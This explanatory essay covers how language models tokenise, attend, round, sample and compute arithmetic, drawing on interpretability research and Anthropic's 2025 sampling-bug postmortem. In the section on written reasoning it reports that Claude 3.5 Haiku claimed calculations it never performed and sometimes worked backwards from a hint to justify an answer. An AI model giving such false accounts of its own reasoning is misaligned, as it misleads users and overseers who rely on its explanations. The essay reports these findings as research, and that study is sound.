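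Tokens seem to be only part of the problem. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25 percent of the 7,790 words tested in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did best, at 89 percent. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.05 on average), while the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. Tokens had a clearer effect when the models had to find a letter's position. The models located the last occurrence of a letter only 32 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's errors correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing that letter.

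Some small models seem to fall back on a fixed guess. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several open models scored close to the 33 percent expected from random answers, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same count, typically "1", whatever the word. Larger models had improved by November 2025. In examples from that month in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly but still failed on variants. Adding an extra r and a stray parenthesis made Gemini answer incorrectly. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The evidence is a few screenshots, so it gives no error rate. Uzan and Pinter note that spelling the word out first or running a short program reduces such errors.

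Glitch tokens cause stranger mistakes. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins described tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically and sometimes insult the user. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user's name, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces others, such as "isSpecialOrderable", to online shop software. The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the text developers used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text they used to train the model. Each string therefore had its own token, but gradient descent hardly ever adjusted the numbers that represent it.

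The problem persists in newer models, though its size depends on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat and spell every token in their vocabularies and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tests. Glitch rates ranged from 11.86 percent of the 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5 percent in the worst-performing model. This definition is broad, since 15 to 29 percent of the flagged tokens failed only the counting test. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, which probably increased the number of failures.

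Some of these failures would matter to users. One model described "fort awesome" as an icon library but "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues repaired such failures by replacing the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85 percent of the glitch tokens on average without changing the model.

The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* has also been cited as evidence of glitch tokens in Claude Opus 5, but it describes something else. The prompt consists of the ordinary words "see the below" and a dash. The poster thinks the model treats this as an unfinished prompt and continues it.

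### Attention over a long context

The network's layers use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each token gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The network compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. A short question about strawberries needs few comparisons. But if the user pastes in a 100,000-token document, each attention unit makes about 5 billion comparisons to read it, then 100,000 for each new token.

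Sparse attention skips most of the earlier tokens. It may use only the most recent ones, or run a quick test to select those that seem relevant. Compressed attention keeps a summary of the earlier tokens, for example by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single key and value. Both save computation, and compression also saves memory.

The error from skipping tokens has a simple form:

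exact result − sparse result = δ × (S − K)

Here δ is the share of the weight that the skipped tokens would have received, S is the weighted average of their values, and K is the weighted average of the values that remain. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 2 and 10. The exact result is 2.2, but skipping the third token lowers it to about 1.33, which is a large change for a token with only a tenth of the weight. Skipping tokens is therefore safe when their weights are tiny or their values are close to those of the remaining tokens, but risky when one unusual sentence in a long document holds the answer.

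DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, uses a small scoring network to select 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. With 100,000 tokens of context, this cuts the number of full comparisons almost fiftyfold, although the small network must still score every earlier token. DeepSeek trained the model further with this selection so its parameters could adapt, and reported benchmark scores close to those of its predecessor, which used full attention. Average scores can still hide failures on the few questions that depend on a skipped passage.

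FlashAttention, by contrast, is faster without leaving anything out, and its result matches the ordinary calculation's apart from rounding. It works through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps running totals of the weights and the weighted values, so the chip never has to write the full table of comparisons to slower memory.

### Rounded weights and selected experts

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, which lets the model fit on fewer chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Quantisation also speeds up generation, because for each new token a chip often spends more time reading weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them.

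Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can space these values 0.1 apart and store a weight of 0.23 as 0.2. With 8 bits and the same range, the spacing would be about 0.006. A single large weight can make the rounding much coarser. If the group also contained a weight of 7, the 4-bit values would be about 0.52 apart, and weights of 0.1 and 0.4 would both become 0.24. Software therefore gives each small group of weights its own scale, which slightly increases storage.

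At 8 bits the rounding error is small, around 2 percent per token in the training experiments of Li and colleagues, and it matters mainly when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Errors are larger at 4 bits unless the model is trained with the rounding so that its parameters can adapt. OpenAI did this in the later training of its 2025 gpt-oss models, which store most of their weights at about 4 bits each.

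Mixture-of-experts models save work by running only some of their experts for each token. A layer that activates eight of its 128 experts does a sixteenth of the work of running them all. Developers train the model with the router in place, so the choice of experts is part of the model's definition, and there is no better version, with every expert running, to measure error against. Researchers can instead measure how reliably the software makes that choice, and Ma and colleagues found that two programs with the same weights often select different experts.

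### Picking the next token

A setting called temperature controls how evenly the software spreads probability over the tokens in the vocabulary. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

Drawing from the full list of tokens would follow the model's distribution exactly, but it would sometimes pick unsuitable ones. If these together hold 1 percent of the probability at each step, an answer of 1,000 tokens will contain about ten of them. Software therefore usually excludes the unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability.

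Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the top-p threshold is 0.9. The first two add up to only 0.80, and the third brings the total to 0.95, so top-p keeps the first three tokens. The software divides their probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1 again, which gives about 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. The other two tokens can no longer occur, even if one of them was the right word. Top-p is a heuristic because a low probability is only a rough sign that a token is wrong.

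The cut-off requires the software to find the largest of perhaps 100,000 probabilities, which is surprisingly expensive on AI chips. These chips are built for multiplying tables of numbers and are much slower at comparing and sorting them. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, calculated that in a typical search on one of Google's TPU chips, there was time for only about four simple operations per value. They proposed an approximate method for finding the K largest values:

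1. Divide all the values into L bins.
2. Keep only the largest value in each bin.
3. Sort these L winners exactly and return the top K.

The method loses a value that belongs in the top K only if a larger one is in the same bin. If the values fall into bins at random, the expected share of the true top K that survives, called the recall, is about

((L − 1)/L)^(K − 1)

For the 50 most likely tokens in a vocabulary of 131,072, split into 1,024 bins of 128 tokens each, the formula gives 95 percent. The final sort then covers 1,024 values instead of 131,072. The 95 percent is a slight underestimate, because the formula counts all the top-50 tokens in a shared bin as lost, even though the best of them is kept. The most likely token is always kept, because no other token in its bin has a higher value.

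JAX, Google's software library for numerical computing, includes a function for this method, with a default recall target of 95 percent. Even the approximate method can be slow. In *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025), selecting the top 2 percent of a layer's values on a newer TPU took nine times as long as the multiplication that produced them.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the large model's output distribution. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The software accepts a drafted token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for that token divided by the draft model's, or always if the ratio is above 1. Suppose the draft model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software accepts a drafted A three times out of four, so A appears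 with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It always accepts a drafted B, and it substitutes B when it rejects A, because the draft model gave B too low a probability. B then appears with a probability of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, as in the large model. A poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change the distribution, apart from rounding errors.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where sampling adds no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens,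 New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but from then on the model was continuing from different text.

Thinking Machines shows that the operations that produce an answer don't depend on which core of a graphics chip finishes first, and that the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result every time. The variation in answers therefore doesn't come from cores finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed.

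A model's output for the same prompt can vary with other users' traffic, because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. Adding the numbers in a different order slightly changes the rounded total, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

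Near ties may also explain why, as Cooper and Watkins reported, many glitch tokens made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature zero.

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines, which the company had not yet fully optimised, took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. Most users would gain little from the change, because the varying answers are not obviously worse on average. Identical answers matter more to researchers who need to repeat an experiment and to engineers who need to know whether a changed answer indicates a bug.

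### The token that disappeared

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three causes, the most complicated of which involved both rounding and approximate top-k.

Claude uses top-p sampling, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. On Google's TPUs, the models computed token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the part of the chip that handled them worked natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, therefore moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have ranked the same token highest sometimes ranked different ones highest, and the likeliest token could be dropped from those available for sampling.

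As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.501. One operation finds this maximum at 32 bits, and another keeps only the tokens whose probability reaches it. If the second operation works in bf16, it rounds that token's probability to 0.5, which is below 0.501, and discards the token.

Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch in precision. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

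It had been masking a second fault, which made the approximate top-k operation sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The results also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

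The problem came from the compiler bug rather than the design of the approximation. As designed, the operation could miss some of the less likely tokens, which would hardly affect the answers, but it would always keep the most likely token, because that token ranks highest in its bin. The bug broke that guarantee. Still, the bug could do harm only because the sampler used this operation, and an approximate operation is harder to test than an exact one. If an exact operation returns a different list from a trusted reference, something is wrong. An approximate one is expected to differ a little, so engineers have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Thinking Machines warns that they may be tempted to loosen that tolerance when a test fails.

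Anthropic ran its usual benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but these checks missed the problem. Claude often recovered from an isolated bad token, so its scores barely moved, and the evaluations were too noisy to detect a small decline. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

Two other faults occurred at the same time. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but after a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, it reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. The other fault was a misconfigured speed-up on TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who had asked a question in English found Thai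 words in the answer. The three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

Anthropic reversed the change to its sampling code and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. During the investigation, its engineers also found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximate version. They switched to the exact operation, moved some more calculations to 32-bit precision and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

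## Do trained networks learn exact procedures or heuristics of their own?

Engineers chose every approximation described so far, such as rounding weights to 4 bits or excluding unlikely tokens, and they can read in the code what each one does. But nobody wrote the rule a language model uses to work out that 226 − 68 is 158. Gradient descent adjusted billions of parameters until such answers became more likely, and it could have produced any internal method that lowered the loss.

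The model might have memorised the problems in its training text, in which case it should fail on new ones. It might have learned an exact procedure such as column subtraction, which works for any pair of numbers. Or it might have learned rules that usually work, which would be heuristics no engineer designed. High scores on ordinary problems don't show which method the model uses, because all three can produce them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore study how the model's parts produce its output.

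### How Llama 3 subtracts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, focusing on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. That model has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long and the model produces the whole answer in one step.

Each layer of such a model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately with thousands of units, or neurons. To find out which parts matter for arithmetic, the researchers used activation patching:

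1. Run the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the output of every part.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one part with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the replacement shifts the model from 158 towards 38, the answer to the other problem.
4. Repeat this for every part and for many pairs of problems.

The measure in step 3 is

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′))/P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r))/P\*(r)]

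where r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other problem, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. The effect is then ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. A part that plays no role in arithmetic has an effect of about zero.

Only a few parts of the attention mechanism mattered, and they copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. To check that these parts made up the whole circuit, the researchers kept them and replaced the output of everything else with its average over many arithmetic problems. On a scale from 0 (everything averaged) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96. This score measures how strongly the model favours the right answer on problems that the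 full model gets right, not its accuracy on arithmetic in general.

Within the late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when it falls within some interval, or when both numbers are the same. A program compared the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with a list of such patterns, and 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one.

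For 226 − 68, each active neuron raises the score of 158 a little, usually along with the scores of many wrong answers. In a simplified example, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. All three boost 158, but only two boost 168 or 178. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

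Switching off neurons showed that the model depends on these rules. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. In Pythia, another of the four models, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to fit the problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

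The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. When it answered wrongly, its neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, either because some did not respond when they should have or because their output favoured it too weakly. An exact procedure would have neither fault. The model did not seem to lack rules for these problems, which had more relevant neurons than the ones it answered correctly.

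The classification has limits. People chose the list of patterns, a neuron needed only a 60 percent overlap to count as a match, and the remaining 9 percent followed no pattern the researchers could identify. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently, since the methods people learn at school handle one digit at a time.

The same neurons seem to do arithmetic however the question is worded. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and lines of Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats, most strongly among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful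 run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activity may already contain the answer, so the result is better evidence of where the model computes the answer than of why the failed run went wrong.

### Rough size and exact digits

The rules in such a bag can also fit together in a more organised way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers traced features, patterns of activity that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and mapped how some activate others. They found two parallel paths.

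One path estimates the size of the answer. The fuller account in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features for adding something near 57 and for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which lead to an estimate near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to "ends in 5". Together the paths give 95.

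The combination can give the right answer even when the estimate is poor. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is still closest to the right one. But an estimate of 88 would be closer to 85 than to the correct answer, 95, and the result would be wrong by exactly 10.

Such errors are common in practice. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833. A language model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of 20 numbers.

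A person who estimates a sum is usually off by a little, and is more likely to confuse 121 with 122 than with 921. The size of the difference hardly affected Llama's accuracy when it compared two numbers. It identified the larger one 94 percent of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 97 percent when they differed only in the tens digit, and 92 percent when they differed only in the hundreds digit.

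Levy and Geva attribute these errors to the way the model stores numbers. They trained simple probes to read a number from the model's internal state, treating each digit t as a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Levy and Geva used probes that read each digit of a number as a position on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91 percent of the time, while a probe for the number's whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The circles also affect the model's output to some extent. When the researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. They acknowledge that the model may also store numbers in other ways.

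A small disturbance can turn 120 into 121 if the number is stored as a single quantity, but it is too weak to change any digit if the digits are stored separately. However, a disturbance strong enough to change a digit can cause an error of 100 as easily as an error of 1.

Memorised sums cannot explain these results. There are about 10^14 possible sums of seven two-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain, and Llama 3 8B gets about half of them right. Claude's addition features are also active outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Anthropic's researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

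Researchers still disagree about how organised the whole process is. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts studies that find loose heuristics with others that find orderly processing of each digit, and treats the question as open. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists circles, straight lines and helices among the shapes that researchers have proposed for stored numbers. The findings can be partly reconciled because Nikankin and colleagues studied single neurons, while Anthropic studied features that may involve many neurons.

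### Why training can favour a shortcut

A trained model may use heuristics because the network was too small for an exact method, or because training failed to find one that would have fit. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using a task simple enough for proofs. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them. Given a graph, a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) must determine whether a path of links connects each pair of nodes.

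An exact method can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected, directly or through other nodes. It represents the graph as a table A, with a 1 wherever two nodes are directly linked, a 1 for each node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself k − 1 times gives A^k, whose entries count the ways of getting from one node to another in k steps, where staying put counts as a step. In a chain of three nodes, the entry for the two ends is 0 in A but 1 in A², because one route leads through the middle. Two nodes in a graph of n nodes are connected exactly when their entry in Aⁿ is above zero.

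Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. They counted a graph as correct only if the model classified every pair of nodes correctly. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate groups with every node linked to all the others in its group.

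The researchers analysed a simplified transformer to learn whether two layers are enough for the exact method. If every node has a list of the nodes within d steps, a layer can compare two nodes' lists and find an overlap when the nodes are up to 2d steps apart. The first node can then add the second node's list to its own. That list extends up to d steps further, so the first node's reach grows from d to 3d. Nodes start with only their direct links, so their reach is 3 steps after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three, or 3^L after L layers.

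Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L. The diameter is the length of the shortest path between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart. They also proved that without negative weights, every such network fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1, provided the graphs have enough nodes. Trained networks stayed within this limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were reliable up to a distance of 9, and three-layer models up to 27.

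The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, so the two-chain graphs were within the limit. The standard models had therefore failed on a problem that two layers should be able to solve.

The training data explains this. Ye and colleagues show that, under assumptions about symmetry, the weights of the simplified network split into two channels. One combines information only between neighbours and so computes powers of A. The other ignores which nodes are linked and treats two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. This heuristic works fairly well on random graphs, where nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two chains because nodes in the middle of either chain have the same number of neighbours.

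Training strengthens one channel or the other depending on the distances in the data. In the mathematical analysis, the network's score z for a pair becomes a probability of connection:

1 − e^(−αz), with α > 0

If two nodes are connected only by paths longer than 3^L, the exact channel gives them a score of zero. The loss for a connected pair grows without limit as its score approaches zero, so gradient descent strengthens the neighbour-counting heuristic, which is the only other way to raise the score. Unconnected pairs weaken the heuristic, because it gives many of them a positive score, which increases the loss. The heuristic shrinks towards zero when most training graphs are within the 3^L limit and grows when enough of them exceed it.

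The remedy is to leave graphs that the network cannot solve exactly out of the training data. Standard two-layer transformers trained only on random graphs with diameters up to 9 solved the two-chain graphs. In the simplified network, a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm as long as the exact channel accounted for more than roughly 90 percent of the weights' total squared size.

Training data that is too easy also causes problems. A one-layer network, which has a diameter limit of 3, did best when its training graphs reached that limit. When their diameters were no greater than 2, it learned a method that failed on longer paths. This may explain why Ye and colleagues' standard models still failed on the two chains after layers were added. The limit alone can't explain that failure, because connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 steps apart and a three-layer network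 has a limit of 27. Extra depth removes the need for the heuristic, but the training graphs may then contain too few long paths for the network to learn the exact method.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys examples from language models. A model asked a two-step question may link the first name in it directly to the answer and skip the intermediate fact. One study in the survey removed the questions that allowed such direct links, and performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Another found models that treated operations as if their order did not matter, which worked until the researchers shuffled the statements in the problem.

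Pan and colleagues also describe networks that move from memorised answers to a general method long after they have mastered the training examples. This change, known as grokking, comes sooner when more of the training examples require the network to combine facts, and ordinary text often has too few such examples. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such change in Pythia's arithmetic. They followed the model from step 23,000, when it first did well, to step 143,000, and its heuristics developed gradually, without replacing any earlier method or giving way to an exact one.

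### Networks that learn to add

Small transformers can learn a reliable procedure for addition under the right conditions. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained networks from scratch on arithmetic with numbers of 5 to 15 digits, giving each digit its own token. All fifteen two-layer addition models in their main comparison learned the same procedure, and most of the addition models were more than 99.999 percent accurate.

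The difficulty is that the model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 445 + 556, it must already know whether a carry will travel through the whole number. The networks solve this in stages:

1. Classify each pair of digits. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less does not, and a sum of 9 produces one only if a carry arrives from the right.
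2. Work through the pairs from right to left and settle the uncertain ones. Here 5 + 6 produces a carry, which turns both 4 + 5 pairs into carries as well, so the answer starts with 1.
3. Add each pair of digits, include the carry from the right, and keep the last digit of the result. This gives 1001.

An earlier one-layer model had learned only part of this. It handled ordinary carries and was right about 99 percent of the time, but it failed on problems such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through several digits. Such problems are rare among random sums, so the model scored well despite failing on them systematically. Quirke and colleagues used a second layer and added rare cases to the training data. Accuracy above 99.999 percent does not prove that the new model learned an exact procedure. The stronger evidence is that they could locate each stage in the network and disrupt it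 by removing the parts responsible.

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, shows how simple rules can combine into a systematic method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained on this task share a method, which the researchers call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem implies that certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. According to the researchers, each neuron responds only to a group of numbers that roughly corresponds to one remainder, and the network combines the groups to find the answer. Earlier researchers had taken differences between individual neurons as evidence that the networks used different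 algorithms.

Nikankin and colleagues found rules about remainders and ranges in Llama 3 too. Simple parts are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an exact method. The three rules in the 158 example would always pick out the right answer if they applied whenever they should. Llama's method counts as a heuristic because its neurons sometimes fail to respond or give the right answer too little support, so combining them doesn't guarantee a correct result.

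Quirke and colleagues' networks received each digit separately, trained on a single task, saw extra examples of rare cases and had enough layers to handle the carries. Llama 3 had none of the first three advantages. It learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, where sums are a small part of the data and a wrong answer adds little to the overall loss.

### Written reasoning and tools

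Most of these experiments required the model to answer at once. For a difficult problem, models in 2026 usually write out intermediate steps (called chain of thought) or run a program. Either method can make a model that answers by heuristics part of an exact procedure.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Pan and colleagues cite proofs that such a network cannot solve problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows, such as graph connectivity. When the model writes out its steps, the earlier results pass through all the layers again with each new token. To add two long numbers, it can write one digit and one carry at a time, and each step needs only the one-digit addition table that Claude 3.5 Haiku had memorised.

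*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) compared direct answers to logic puzzles with written proofs. A puzzle might state that 0 and 2 are true, that 0 and 2 together imply 4, and that 4 implies 3, and then ask whether 3 follows. Randomly generated puzzles contain shortcuts. For example, statements that occurred more often in a puzzle were more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers reduced this correlation to 0.08 by adding pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers. They also trained their eight-layer networks on written proofs and direct answers together.

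With these changes and enough layers, networks that answered directly did nearly as well as those that wrote out their reasoning, across puzzles of different sizes and structures. But networks trained on proofs of up to six steps still needed to write out their reasoning to handle longer proofs. On puzzles generated by a different method, training on written proofs raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points when the puzzles were no larger and the proofs no longer than in training. The gain was less than 1 point on larger puzzles with longer proofs. Vompa and Tammet also report that recent open language models trained with reinforcement learning are good at deduction when they write out the steps but do worse when they answer directly.

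Writing out the steps doesn't by itself make a model's procedure exact. The model still predicts each step with learned rules, and a small chance of error per step adds up over a long solution. Pan and colleagues cite a block-stacking test in which written reasoning helped only when the problems resembled the examples in the prompt. A comparison over 20 benchmarks found that written reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic.

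The written steps may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers asked it how. It described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers had found the same two parallel paths as before. The model had learned how to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned how to do it through gradient descent. On harder problems, the mismatch affects the reasoning itself. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

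A calculator or a short program removes the arithmetic errors. If the model writes 226 − 68 in Python, the computer returns 158 by an exact method. But the model still uses learned rules to recognise that it needs the tool, choose the operation and copy the numbers. It might write an addition when a shopkeeper's question about stock calls for a subtraction, and the program would then add the numbers correctly but give the shopkeeper the wrong answer. Checking the program's output catches only some of these mistakes.

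### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small networks are most useful for showing what networks can learn. Quirke and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn a reliable carrying procedure by gradient descent, while Ye and colleagues showed that one can learn a shortcut even when it has the capacity for the exact method. We can't infer from either result how often large language models do one or the other, because the small networks were trained on a single task with clear right answers, while a large model learns thousands of tasks at once from text of uneven quality.

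Some findings hold across a range of model sizes. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Naganna and colleagues for versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The digit errors in GPT-4o suggest that a leading commercial model of 2024 had something in common with Llama, although different mechanisms can produce similar errors.

The leading models of 2026 are harder to study in this way. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and they estimated that their method captured only a fraction of the computation. A modern model may write thousands of words before it answers. Claims about how these models work internally therefore rest mostly on their behaviour and on analogy with older models.

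The analogy between large language models and Ye and colleagues' networks is plausible but untested. Ordinary text is full of answers without the steps that led to them, such as the product of two large numbers or the verdict in a complicated case. If a model cannot compute such an answer within its layers, gradient descent can still lower the loss by strengthening the model's reliance on any clue that makes a good guess more likely. Ye and colleagues' remedy was to calculate the limit for graphs and remove every example beyond it. Developers cannot filter a large language model's training data this way because nobody knows the corresponding limit for most of its tasks.

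## What happens when a system optimises against an approximate score?

Many AI systems produce several options and keep the one with the highest score. Go programs choose moves this way, and reinforcement learning makes a language model's highest-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator that assigns the scores is usually a neural network and may rely on learned heuristics like those in Llama's arithmetic. Even if its scores are right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option may come first either because it is the best or because the evaluator overrated it.

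*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A company that picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect the result to fall short of the estimate, even if its analysts don't overrate projects on average.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose several options are equally good, and the evaluator adds an independent error to each score. The errors follow the standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. With two options, the higher error equals the average of the two errors plus half the gap between them. The first part is zero on average, and the mean gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the winning score is too high by about 0.56 on average.

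The excess averages 1.54 with 10 options, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. It has no upper limit, but it grows more and more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for n options.

The excess shrinks in proportion to the evaluator's errors. If a better evaluator's errors are half as large, the winner among 1,000 options has an excess of 1.62. That is still slightly more than the cruder evaluator's 1.54 with 10 options, so a system can lose the benefit of a better evaluator by searching through more options.

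Correlated errors also weaken the effect. If the evaluator overrates every option by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. More generally, if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to about 1.25 for 100 options.

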